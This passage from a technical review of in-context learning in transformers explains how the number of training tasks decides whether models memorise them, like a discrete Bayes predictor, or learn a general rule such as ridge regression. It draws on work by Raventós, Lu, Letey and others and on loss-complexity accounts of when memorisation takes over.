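After one example, the task w = 1 misses the label by 2 and the task w = −1 misses it by 4. Their likelihoods are e⁻⁸ and e⁻³², so w = 1 has about 26 billion times the weight of w = −1, and further examples increase this ratio. The discrete predictor therefore returns almost exactly 1 · 2 = 2. Both likelihoods are tiny, which is evidence that neither task is right, but the formula divides by their sum, which discards this evidence.

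Ridge estimates the slope as 3k/(k + 0.25) after k examples, which is 2.4 after one example and 2.93 after ten. The table shows the predictions for this task and for the seen task w = 1.

| Task | Examples | Discrete predictor | Ridge | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, w = 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 6 |
| New, w = 3 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.85 | 6 |
| Seen, w = 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2 |
| Seen, w = 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2 |

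On the seen task, the discrete predictor does better than ridge, especially after a single example, because it only has to distinguish 1 from −1, whereas ridge has to estimate a slope that could be any number. With noisy labels, the expected squared error in the slope after one example is about 0.07 for the discrete predictor and 0.20 for ridge. On new slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution, ridge's error is again 0.20 after one example and approaches zero as examples accumulate. The discrete predictor's error is 0.43 after one example and levels off at 0.40.

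More examples can even make the discrete predictor worse. For this list, its formula simplifies to ŵ = tanh(Σxᵢyᵢ/σ²), where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. If the new task is w = 0, halfway between the listed tasks, the labels are pure noise. The sum in the formula tends to move away from zero as examples accumulate, which pushes the estimate towards 1 or −1. After ten examples, the estimate is within 0.1 of either 1 or −1 in about four cases out of five. Ridge's estimate is centred on the correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

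### Which predictor a trained transformer resembles

Raventós and colleagues tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. They used 8-dimensional linear tasks, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main model had the GPT-2 architecture with 8 layers. For each run, they drew a list of M tasks and trained on 128 million prompts, each with fresh inputs and noise. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, each task appeared in about 7,800 prompts. They measured the model's error on fresh prompts from the training tasks and on new tasks from the normal distribution. They also measured the average squared distance between the model's predictions and those of each reference predictor.

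With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed the discrete predictor's. The transformer was optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved towards ridge's on both training and new tasks. The discrete predictor also approaches ridge as tasks are added, but much more slowly, so the transformer eventually did much better on new tasks.

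The researchers then gave the model two and four times as many prompts without adding any tasks. Up to a point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, this brought the model closer to the discrete predictor, as one might expect if more prompts per task make memorisation easier. With more tasks than that, the extra training brought the model closer to ridge, on both training tasks and new tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses the task diversity threshold. Performance on new tasks starts to improve with far fewer tasks, at about 2⁶, and improves gradually from there.

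A model's predictions can differ from ridge because it calculates imprecisely or because it relies on the training tasks. More training makes the calculation more precise for any number of training tasks. Below the threshold number of tasks, it also makes the model rely more on the training tasks, which increases error on a new task by more than the added precision reduces it. Above the threshold, the model's reliance on the training tasks did not increase over the training lengths in these experiments, so more training only improved precision. More data from the same tasks can therefore make a model worse at new tasks if there are too few training tasks.

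The total number of prompts per task mattered, not how they were divided among training steps. Doubling the number of steps had the same effect as doubling the batch size (the number of prompts per step), and halving one while doubling the other did not change how the finished model behaved.

### Success on new tasks at a higher training loss

The central finding of Raventós and colleagues is that the transformer succeeded on new tasks only where its training loss stayed above the lowest achievable value. The discrete predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and with more than about 64 of these tasks, the transformer's error on them was higher. A perfectly optimised model would have matched the discrete predictor and failed on new tasks.

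The transformer trained on a long list of tasks had a positive Bayes gap on prompts from the training tasks and a gap close to zero on prompts from the normal distribution. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the list of training tasks.

The discrete predictor and ridge still differ substantially at the threshold, so the result is not trivial. With 2¹⁵ training tasks in 8 dimensions, the transformer matches ridge on new tasks, while the discrete predictor does much worse.

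Storing the training tasks imprecisely does not by itself explain the transformer's accuracy on new tasks. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each task in the discrete predictor's prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The smoothed predictor did better than the original, but the transformer still outperformed it from 2¹³ training tasks onwards.

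They also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks. They mixed pairs of training vectors in varying proportions and rescaled each mixture to the pair's average length, because the mixtures would otherwise have been unusually short. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer performed like the discrete predictor at every proportion and did worse than ridge at the midpoint. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it beat the discrete predictor at the midpoint but not ridge, and with 2¹⁵ tasks it matched ridge there too.

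#### Early stopping

Another possible explanation is that models with long lists had not trained for long enough to memorise them. Raventós and colleagues examined this with a smaller transformer of 4 layers, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With short lists, its predictions on new tasks first approached ridge and then moved away towards the discrete predictor. For lists of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the step at which it came closest to ridge followed

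t* ∝ M^0.47,

so a list four times as long roughly doubled the time before memorisation took over.

Stopping training at t* would give a short-list model better predictions on new tasks. But its loss on the training tasks keeps falling after that point, so only a test on new tasks would show when to stop.

With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the power law no longer held, and the distance to ridge was still falling at the end of 2 million steps. This longer run used eight times as much data as the starting configuration, but the threshold did not change. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that undertraining alone does not cause the threshold, though they acknowledge that every run was finite and its learning rate shrank towards zero.

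The researchers also averaged the weights of a small transformer trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. With lists of about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged model had nearly the same training loss as the two originals, but with shorter lists its loss was much higher. The models trained on the longer lists had therefore reached the same region of weights as the models trained on unlimited tasks, which had no list to memorise.

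#### The shape of the source

Raventós and colleagues also drew task weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. Ridge is not optimal for such tasks, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as their reference. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and beyond it the models approached the reference's error on new tasks. So with enough training tasks, a model's predictions come to reflect the distribution the tasks came from, rather than simply defaulting to ridge when the model fails to memorise them.

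### Dimension, weight decay and model size

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, using a larger transformer and keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, so it about doubled each time the dimension doubled. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of training tasks needed to have one close to every likely new task, which increases exponentially with dimension. The discrete predictor depends on having a training task close to the new one. With 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, it moved further from ridge as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested.

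Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the threshold, but it also made predictions beyond the threshold less similar to those of ridge regression. The threshold only marks where more training starts to help, so a lower one does not mean better answers on new tasks.

The 8-layer transformer needed about eight times as many training tasks as the 4-layer one to reach the threshold. Adding layers to the smaller model or widening its internal vectors raised its threshold, but widening the 8-layer model's vectors had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits how much the smaller model can memorise but no longer limits the larger one. Enlarging a small model without adding tasks could therefore move it from above the threshold to below it.

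### What later work confirmed

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) repeated the regression experiment with almost the same settings. By the end of training, models matched the discrete predictor when trained on up to 2⁶ tasks and ridge when trained on 2¹² or more. Models trained on 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks matched neither. These were also the models whose error on new tasks fell as low as ridge's early in training, then rose to a level between those of the two predictors. The paper calls this "forgetting" and finds more of it in higher dimensions.

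The same paper extends the result to a nonlinear problem. With ten inputs, there are 55 products of two inputs, counting squares. Each class of functions used its own set of 10 of these products, and the researchers trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 classes. Models trained on few classes did badly on unseen ones. Models trained on many classes had almost the same error on seen and unseen classes, but, as in the linear case, their error on the seen classes was higher than that of models trained on few.

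Networks without attention also shift from the discrete predictor to ridge regression. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks, made this shift quickly as the list of training tasks grew. The transformer made it with somewhat fewer tasks.

Researchers have also reproduced the reversal in the effect of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes training with equations. With 10-dimensional inputs, 100 examples per prompt and a task diversity of 10, the test loss rises during training while the training loss falls. At a diversity of 100, both fall throughout. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same three patterns across several kinds of task: models memorise immediately at low diversity, generalise temporarily at moderate diversity,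 and generalise at high diversity in a way that often lasts.

### What later work revised

The threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks does not hold in general. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used the same number of dimensions and examples but a 2-layer transformer and half the noise variance. Its finished models resembled the discrete predictor up to 128 tasks and ridge from 362 tasks. The results differ partly because Carroll and colleagues ask which predictor the finished model resembles, while Raventós and colleagues ask whether further training moves the model towards ridge or away from it. For linear attention, Lu and colleagues derive an exact transition at about one task per dimension, which would be about 8 tasks in 8 dimensions.

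Researchers also disagree about whether a fixed threshold exists. Raventós and colleagues expected that with unlimited data per task, the change would become a sharp transition at a finite number of tasks. But in Cagnetta and Christensen's model of documents with hidden topics, memorising the topics becomes worthwhile once the number of words in the training data exceeds the number of topics times the vocabulary size. One-layer transformers followed this predicted scale closely. On this account, adding topics only delays the loss of general ability, because with enough data a model will memorise any number of them unless regularisation or limits on its size or training time prevent it.

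*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* supports a lasting threshold instead. Its tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It finds two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower one, the network never reaches the best general solution. Between the two, it learns that solution and later switches to memorising the chains. The switch takes longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold, in a pattern that suggests it would never happen above that threshold.

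Both findings can hold, because Cagnetta and Christensen assume a model with enough capacity to store every topic, while the network with the upper threshold seems unable to store so many chains reliably. For regression, the question remains open. Carroll and colleagues note that a Bayesian account of training predicts that ridge should always give way eventually, and they could not determine why it did not. They consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change late in training as possible causes. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the threshold in a small transformer to the relative speeds at which it learns the two solutions, not to limited capacity.

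Apparent effects of the number of tasks may also come from other quantities that change with it. When the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves less data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates these two factors in a setting where a group of rarer tasks shares a tenth of the training data. The model stopped retrieving stored tasks as the group grew and each task's share shrank. When the researchers kept each task's share constant, the model kept retrieving them at every group size up to 256. That limit is far below the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, which did not move when they used up to four times as much data per task.

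*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that a predictor's behaviour on new tasks depends on how closely the overall statistics of the listed tasks resemble those of draws from a normal distribution. Longer lists usually resemble such draws more closely, but a short list can be built to do so. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions. The lists all had the same mean and spread, but the researchers adjusted some to change their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an unadjusted list, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then memorised the tasks. When the researchers reduced the list's excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value, memorisation began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis entirely, the transformer kept its general solution until training ended, even though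 the list still had only 256 tasks.

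## How does the number of training tasks affect errors on unseen ones?

Lu and colleagues derived formulas for linear attention trained on linear regression. The formulas explain why the task gap, the difference between errors on unseen tasks and training tasks, closes when the number of training tasks is about equal to the input dimension.

### Linear attention with one trained matrix

Lu and colleagues draw k task vectors before training and then generate n training prompts. Each prompt uses one of these vectors, w, and contains ℓ examples and a query. Each input x consists of d random numbers with variance 1/d, and its label y is w·x plus noise with variance ρ. The entries of w have variance 1, so w·x also has variance 1, and ρ is the noise-to-signal ratio.

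A linear attention layer receives the prompt as a table with one column per example, with a zero in place of the query's label. It multiplies the table by copies of itself and by trained matrices, and the number that ends up in place of the zero is the prediction. Multiplied out, the prediction has four terms. Lu and colleagues drop two of them, one because it doesn't involve the labels and the other because it uses only a single direction of the inputs. A third term, based on the average squared label, vanishes from the final formulas. What remains is

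ŷ = xᵀ Γ ŵ, with ŵ = (d/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where x is the query and Γ is a trained matrix with d rows and d columns. The vector ŵ is a rough estimate of the task. On average it equals w, but each of its components fluctuates with variance s = (1 + ρ)d/ℓ, so longer contexts make it more accurate.

If Γ is the identity matrix, the prediction is ŵ·x, which is nearly correct for any task when the context is long. Lu and colleagues point out that this model would need no training in this setting. Training instead chooses the Γ that minimizes the squared error on the n prompts plus a small penalty on large entries. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, this is a ridge regression with an explicit solution. The formulas below give the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

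The calculation lets all four sizes grow together, with three ratios held constant:

- α = ℓ/d, the number of examples per dimension
- κ = k/d, the number of training tasks per dimension
- τ = n/d², the number of training prompts per entry of Γ

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains these choices. A model needs on the order of d examples to estimate a task with d unknown weights, and as many tasks to estimate how tasks vary. It needs on the order of d² prompts because Γ has d² entries. In 100 dimensions, α = 10, κ = 0.5 and τ = 10 correspond to 1,000 examples per prompt, 50 tasks and 100,000 prompts.

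### The task gap

Lu and colleagues calculate the seen-task and new-task errors as averages of (y − ŷ)². Both include the noise in the query's own label, so neither can fall below ρ. When contexts are long and prompts are plentiful, so that α and τ both go to infinity with a fixed ratio c* = α/τ, the task gap g (new-task error minus seen-task error) is

g = (1 − κ) · (1 + c*ρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ < 1,

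g = 0 for κ > 1.

For κ = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and c* = 0.2, this gives 0.5 · (1 + 0.2 · 0.0099) ≈ 0.50. The seen-task error in this limit is just the noise, 0.01, so the new-task error is about 0.51. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 1.01. (Lu and colleagues print c* as τ/α, but their formulas for the two errors imply α/τ. With the printed definition, a ratio τ/α of 0.2 would correspond to c* = 5 here and a gap of about 0.52. Letey gives the formula for c* = 1, where the two definitions agree.)

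The factor 1 − κ comes from directions in which the training tasks never vary. The trained Γ depends on the tasks almost entirely through the matrix R = (1/k) Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ, which measures how much they vary in each direction. With enough prompts, Γ multiplies the estimate ŵ by r/(r + s) in a direction where the tasks have variance r. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, r = 0 in 50 directions, so Γ multiplies ŵ by zero there. This lowers the training error, because during training ŵ contains only fluctuation in those directions. But a new task has on average half of its squared length in those directions, and the model discards that half.

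The other factor comes from the limited number of prompts. In the unused directions, ŵ is so small during training that the prompts barely constrain the corresponding entries of Γ, and without a penalty these entries are fitted to noise in the training labels. This adds little error on seen tasks, where the entries multiply only small fluctuations, but more on a new task, where they multiply a full-size signal. The correction therefore grows with the noise and the context length and shrinks as prompts are added.

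The change is gradual at finite sizes. The table lists values calculated from Lu and colleagues' exact formulas with ρ = 0.01, α = 10 and τ = 10.

| Training tasks per dimension | Seen-task error | New-task error | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.256 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.003 |

Adding training tasks lowers the error on new tasks but raises the error on seen ones, because the model can no longer reduce its error by ignoring some directions. When there are many training tasks, the gap between the two errors shrinks in proportion to 1/κ, so ten times as many tasks reduce it to about a tenth.

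The model is far from optimal even where the gap has almost closed. Under the same conditions, ridge regression has an error of 0.011, about a tenth of the error in the last row. Linear attention relies on ŵ, which varies with the particular inputs in the context even when the labels have no noise, whereas ridge regression accounts for those inputs when it estimates w.

### Why about d tasks are enough

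R covers every direction once the list contains d linearly independent tasks, and d random vectors are almost always linearly independent. None of these tasks has to be close to the new one, whereas the discrete Bayes predictor needs a stored task nearby.

Lu and colleagues calculate the discrete predictor's gap for very long contexts, where it picks the training task nearest to the true one. In high dimensions, random task vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the nearest of 50 tasks in 100 dimensions is far away, and using it gives a larger error than always answering zero. Linear attention reaches a gap of 0.5 with 50 tasks. To match that, the discrete predictor would need roughly 10¹⁹ random training tasks, enough for one to lie within about 41 degrees of a typical new task. When the number of training tasks k is very large, the gap shrinks as k^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the dimension, so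 halving it in 100 dimensions takes nearly 10¹⁵ times as many tasks.

Linear attention needs so few tasks partly because it cannot memorise them individually. Its single matrix Γ can encode which directions the training tasks occupy, but it cannot compare a context with each stored task and select the best match. Once the tasks cover all directions, Γ contains little other information about them. Larger transformers can memorise a list of tasks, as those of Raventós and colleagues did, so the result for linear attention does not show that d tasks are enough in general.

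### When more prompts or longer contexts increase the error

With a long list of tasks, a model can still do badly on new prompts because it has seen too few training prompts. When both α and κ are very large, the seen-task and new-task errors are equal, and Lu and colleagues' formula reduces to

error = 1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1,

error = ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1.

In 100 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, the error falls from 0.52 with 5,000 prompts to 0.20 with 9,000. It then rises to 1.01 with 9,900 and becomes infinite at 10,000, before falling to 0.02 with 20,000, a pattern called double descent.

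Up to 10,000 prompts, Γ has enough entries to fit every training label exactly, so the training error is zero. With few prompts, many matrices fit the labels, and the vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest entries. Near 10,000, few matrices still fit, and the one that matches all the labels, including their noise, has very large entries. With more prompts than entries, no matrix can fit all the noise, and the noise begins to average out. A stronger penalty lowers the peak in error on unseen tasks.

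Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent in models that see fresh data at every step, as large language models mostly do. The peak in error arises because training fits one fixed set of prompts as closely as possible.

Longer contexts can also increase the new-task error, even though they make ŵ more accurate. Training and test prompts have the same length in this model, so changing α affects both. For κ = 0.5, τ = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the new-task error is 0.596 at 10 examples per dimension, 0.573 at 30, 0.599 at 100 and 1.09 at 1,000. The last value is worse than always answering zero, although the seen-task error has fallen to 0.012. The unused directions are again the cause. Fluctuations in these directions shrink as contexts get longer, so fitting the label noise takes larger entries in Γ, which distort predictions on new tasks.

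If κ is at most 1 and at most τ, the error on new tasks grows without limit as contexts lengthen. If κ and τ are both above 1, the error approaches ρ + ρκ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1)), which is 0.03 for κ = τ = 2 and ρ = 0.01.

The error grows without limit only when the penalty is almost zero. If the context becomes infinitely long before the penalty shrinks to zero, the formula gives a finite error. Lu and colleagues nevertheless found that the error followed the growing curve in simulations with very small penalties. They note that increasing the penalty with context length could prevent this growth, but leave open whether doing so is well justified.

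### Unproved steps and tests on full transformers

Lu and colleagues have not proved all of these formulas. They prove exact averages for a single prompt with a given task, and they express both test errors through the inverse of a large random matrix built from all n prompts. To find the typical behaviour of that inverse, they simplify the matrix in several steps. For example, they replace each prompt's contribution with its average for that task, and a quantity that differs slightly between tasks with its overall average. They argue, but do not prove, that the errors these replacements introduce vanish in high dimensions. They also give all task vectors the same length in the derivation, which made no visible difference in simulations with more than about 80 dimensions. In simulations with about 100 dimensions, the measured errors closely matched the formulas.

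They then tested the main predictions on fuller architectures: linear attention with all its matrices, softmax attention alone, and two or three blocks of softmax attention followed by a small feed-forward network. All showed double descent. In theory, the number of prompts at which a model stops fitting its training data perfectly should grow as d². The measured exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three.

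The researchers also measured the two-block transformer's task gap in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The three curves nearly coincided when plotted against the number of tasks per dimension, which supports the prediction that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension d. The gap approached zero slightly below one task per dimension, so this transformer may need fewer tasks than linear attention.

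This threshold is much lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, but Lu and colleagues' transformer had far less opportunity to memorise. It had only two blocks and trained repeatedly on 10d² prompts (64,000 in 80 dimensions), whereas Raventós and colleagues used 128 million.

### When training and test tasks vary in different directions

So far, new tasks have come from the same source as the training tasks, and that source has varied equally in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, remove both restrictions. Training tasks have a covariance matrix C_train, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and test tasks have another, C_test. The test error of linear attention is then the sum of two parts:

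error = e_scalar + (1/d) · tr(C_test K).

The trace tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first part, e_scalar, depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The second part is the alignment measure, and a high value means poor alignment. The matrix K depends on the training tasks, and for τ > 1 it is

K = q F(s) − s² F′(s).

Here F(s) is the typical value of (R + sI)⁻¹ for a list of k training tasks, and F′ is its derivative. As before, s is the size of the fluctuations in ŵ, but it now equals the noise plus the average signal variance of the training tasks, divided by α. The number q reflects the training error, and in Lu and colleagues' setting it equals the seen-task error divided by τ.

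The formula is easier to read for a long list of tasks and a single direction in which they have variance r. The value of K in that direction is

q/(r + s) + s²/(r + s)².

The model multiplies its estimate by r/(r + s), so it misses a fraction s/(r + s) of the signal. The second term is the square of that fraction. The first term is the extra error from fitting Γ to a limited number of prompts. Both terms are largest where r is small, so the measure is high if the test tasks vary mainly in directions where the training tasks vary little. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering for τ > 1 and conjecture that it also holds for fewer prompts.

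#### More training tasks, higher test error

Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.99 in half of the directions (the strong ones) and 0.01 in the other half (the weak ones). Let ρ = 0.01 and α = 2, with unlimited prompts, so s = 0.505 and q = 0. With very few training tasks, Γ is close to zero in most directions, and the error on almost any new task is about 1.01. With many training tasks, Γ multiplies the estimate by 0.80 in the strong directions and by 0.02 in the weak ones. For test tasks of the same overall size, the error then falls to 0.21 if they lie entirely in the strong directions and rises to 1.13 if they lie entirely in the weak ones.

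The long list increases error on the second group because the model has learned to keep most of its estimate ŵ in the strong directions. A test task from the weak directions has no signal in the strong directions, but ŵ still fluctuates there, and most of that fluctuation carries over into the prediction. The model also still discards almost all of the signal in the weak directions.

Letey and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 120 dimensions, where the training variances decreased evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. When the test tasks matched the training distribution well, the error fell steadily as they added training tasks. When the match was poor, the error could fall over one range of task counts and rise over another, or rise throughout. More training tasks help a model learn the training distribution more precisely, which is useful only to the extent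 that the test tasks resemble it.

#### Training on the test distribution

Letey and colleagues show that even when the distribution of the test tasks is known, drawing the training tasks from it is not always the best choice. In their example, the variance of both training and test tasks in direction j falls as j^(−p), with p = 0.9 for the test tasks. When there were few training tasks, a larger p in training lowered the test error by concentrating the training tasks in the directions that matter most. Too large a p raised the error again, and the advantage faded once there were enough training tasks to reveal the weaker directions as well.

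A simpler case with 100 dimensions shows why. Suppose contexts are long, noise is low and prompts are plentiful, so that the model captures exactly the directions its training tasks span. Suppose also that ten directions hold 90% of the test tasks' variance and the other 90 share the remaining 10%. Ten training tasks span at most ten directions, so they can capture at most 90% of the test variance. Ten tasks drawn only from the strong directions reach this maximum. Ten tasks drawn from the test distribution also include some of the weak directions, so the directions they span are tilted away from the strong ones and capture less. With 100 tasks, drawing from the test distribution captures all the variance, while drawing only from the strong directions still misses 10%.

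For τ > 1 and test tasks of a fixed overall size, Letey and colleagues show that a model trained on a given distribution has the lowest error when all test tasks lie along the strongest direction of its training tasks. A model can therefore have a lower error on a narrow test distribution than on its own training distribution, so a low error on shifted tasks doesn't by itself show that the model handles shifts well.

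#### The measure in a nonlinear transformer

Letey and colleagues also tested whether the alignment measure predicts the errors of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. They used 20-dimensional tasks, kept the training covariance fixed and varied the test covariance, then compared how well four measures ranked the errors. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.99 for their measure. It was 0.98 for a simplified version based on F(s) alone and 0.96 for tr(C_test C_train⁻¹), which does not account for the limited number of tasks and examples. It was only 0.39 for centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between representations.

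The measure therefore also works outside the model it was derived for, but mostly because it reflects whether the test tasks vary in directions where the training tasks vary little, which even the crude measure captures. The test was also limited to covariances that share the same directions and differ only in the variance along each.

### Classification

A classification model predicts a category, so it can answer correctly even if its estimate of the task is poor. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) studied a model much like the reduced linear attention layer in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*. Each task is a random vector μ of length R. Points labelled +1 come from a normal distribution centred on μ, and points labelled −1 from one centred on −μ. The model estimates μ by averaging the context inputs, each multiplied by its label. It then combines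 this estimate with the query through a trained matrix and answers with the sign of the result.

One experiment used 500 dimensions, 20 examples per prompt and R = 6.45, and varied the number of tasks in each training batch. At the first measurement, accuracy on new tasks was about 56% with 50 tasks per batch, 95% with 1,000 and 98% with 2,000. Even with 50 tasks per batch, it reached 100% within 25 training steps.

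These results are compatible with a requirement of about one training task per dimension, but Chandrupatla and colleagues do not test it. They generate a batch of tasks at every step. If the tasks are new each time, 25 steps with 50 tasks each already amount to 1,250 tasks, or 2.5 per dimension. They never restrict training to a fixed list of tasks or compare seen tasks with new ones.

Accuracy would also be a weak test of the gap in this setting. If the trained matrix kept only half of the 500 directions, the model would still classify more than 99.9% of new queries correctly, because the remaining directions almost always give the right sign, whereas in regression the same matrix would lose half of the signal.

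## Why does training sometimes produce the general rule rather than the memorised one?

Transformers trained on many tasks end up close to ridge regression, the general rule, even though the discrete Bayes predictor has a lower loss on those tasks. This is harder to explain than a choice between models of equal loss, which a slight preference could decide. Here, something must favour the general rule strongly enough to outweigh its higher loss.

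Researchers have proposed that the general rule is simpler, that the network lacks the capacity to store the whole list of training tasks, or that training reaches the general rule before the memorised one. An explanation also has to account for why models trained on lists of moderate length often learn the general rule and later lose it, which is called transience. And it should account for why models with a higher loss than the discrete predictor settle on the predictor that is right for new tasks, when many other predictors also have a loss above the minimum.

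### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* treats training as a gradual weighing of evidence. It assumes that the network mixes the predictions of a memorising predictor M and a general predictor G, and that each one's share is its probability given the training data. That probability depends on how well the predictor fits the data and on how simple it is. After N training steps on a list of D tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

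η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the amount by which M's average training loss is lower than G's. ΔK = ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) compares their complexities, K_M and K_G. The network's prediction is then

σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G, with σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The researchers fit the constants α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained models. With α between 0 and 1, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps, because a network's loss typically falls as a power of its training time. β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

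Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor. Nobody can calculate that length, so the researchers compressed each predictor's Python code and stored data with four standard compression tools and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. The memorising predictor has to store the task list, so its file grows with D.

Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10. After 5,000 steps, η is about −2.9, and the memorising predictor has 5% of the weight. The two predictors have equal weight at 10,000 steps, and by 20,000 the memorising predictor has 98%. In general, the balance tips at

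N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list raises ΔK. It also lowers ΔL, because the two predictors give increasingly similar answers. If a longer list doubles ΔK and halves ΔL in this example, N* rises from 10,000 to 160,000 steps. When the list is very short, ΔK is small and ΔL is large, so the model memorises almost at once. When it is very long, N* can exceed any practical amount of training.

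#### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula in three settings:

- In the balls-and-urns setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of m types of ball, and the model predicts the next draw from the draws so far. The memorising predictor compares the draws with the stored urns. The general one counts: if a type has come up k times in n draws, its probability is (k + 1)/(n + m).
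- In linear regression, the two predictors are the discrete Bayes predictor and ridge regression.
- In classification, each task is an item with a fixed label. The context shows noisy copies of several items with their labels, and the query is another noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor looks the query up in its stored list and ignores the context. The general one copies the labels of the most similar items in the context.

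For each configuration, they trained 11 transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks and recorded predictions throughout training. They fitted the three constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity. Over 72 configurations, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions and matched 92% of their classifications. In the urn setting, the rank correlation was 0.97.

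Part of this success is to be expected, because the finished models lie close to one predictor or the other and a mixture of the two is bound to resemble them. The formula also gives the share of each predictor for every list length and training time, using only three constants. An earlier method fitted the share separately for every combination, which in many cases required more than 900 numbers.

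The measure of complexity is the weakest part of this explanation. In three classification configurations, the two compressed files were about the same size for short lists, yet the transformers clearly memorised. The researchers had to multiply the size of the general predictor's code by five to make the formula fit. Evidently, a short Python program is not always easy for a transformer to implement. Wider feed-forward layers also made models memorise more, which the formula can match only with a smaller fitted β.

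The formula also implies that a model with enough training should memorise completely, but many models levelled off before that. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer to the predicted path. In regression, however, this effect appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but not when it took 5,000. In the urn setting, the time before memorisation took over grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, though in the last two cases it was longer than the formula predicts.

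#### A second measure of complexity

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. After n samples, the log odds in favour of ridge are

(complexity gap) · ln n − (loss gap) · n.

The second term eventually dominates, however small the loss gap. With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, ridge has the advantage until about 9,100 samples.

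Complexity here is the local learning coefficient, a count of effective parameters that depends on the network. The researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises when they perturb the trained weights. A solution in a broad, flat region of weights has a low coefficient because most small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

As the theory requires, the coefficient of memorising transformers rose with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge-like transformers at about the number of tasks where transience begins. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, although storing more tasks should take more parameters. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only partly implemented the discrete predictor. Another limitation is that the theory describes Bayesian inference, and no one has shown that gradient training follows the same law.

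### Four predictors and two thresholds

Describing a model sometimes takes more than two predictors. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, each task is a Markov chain over ten states, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state of a sequence. The network can memorise the training chains or generalise, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of adjacent pairs. The table shows the four predictors for the sequence A B A C A B A.

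| Predictor | What it does with the sequence |
|---|---|
| General, single states | Predicts from overall frequencies: A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| General, pairs | Predicts from what followed A before: B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Memorising, single states | Uses overall frequencies to identify a stored chain, then applies that chain's probabilities |
| Memorising, pairs | Uses the observed transitions to identify a stored chain, then applies that chain's probabilities |

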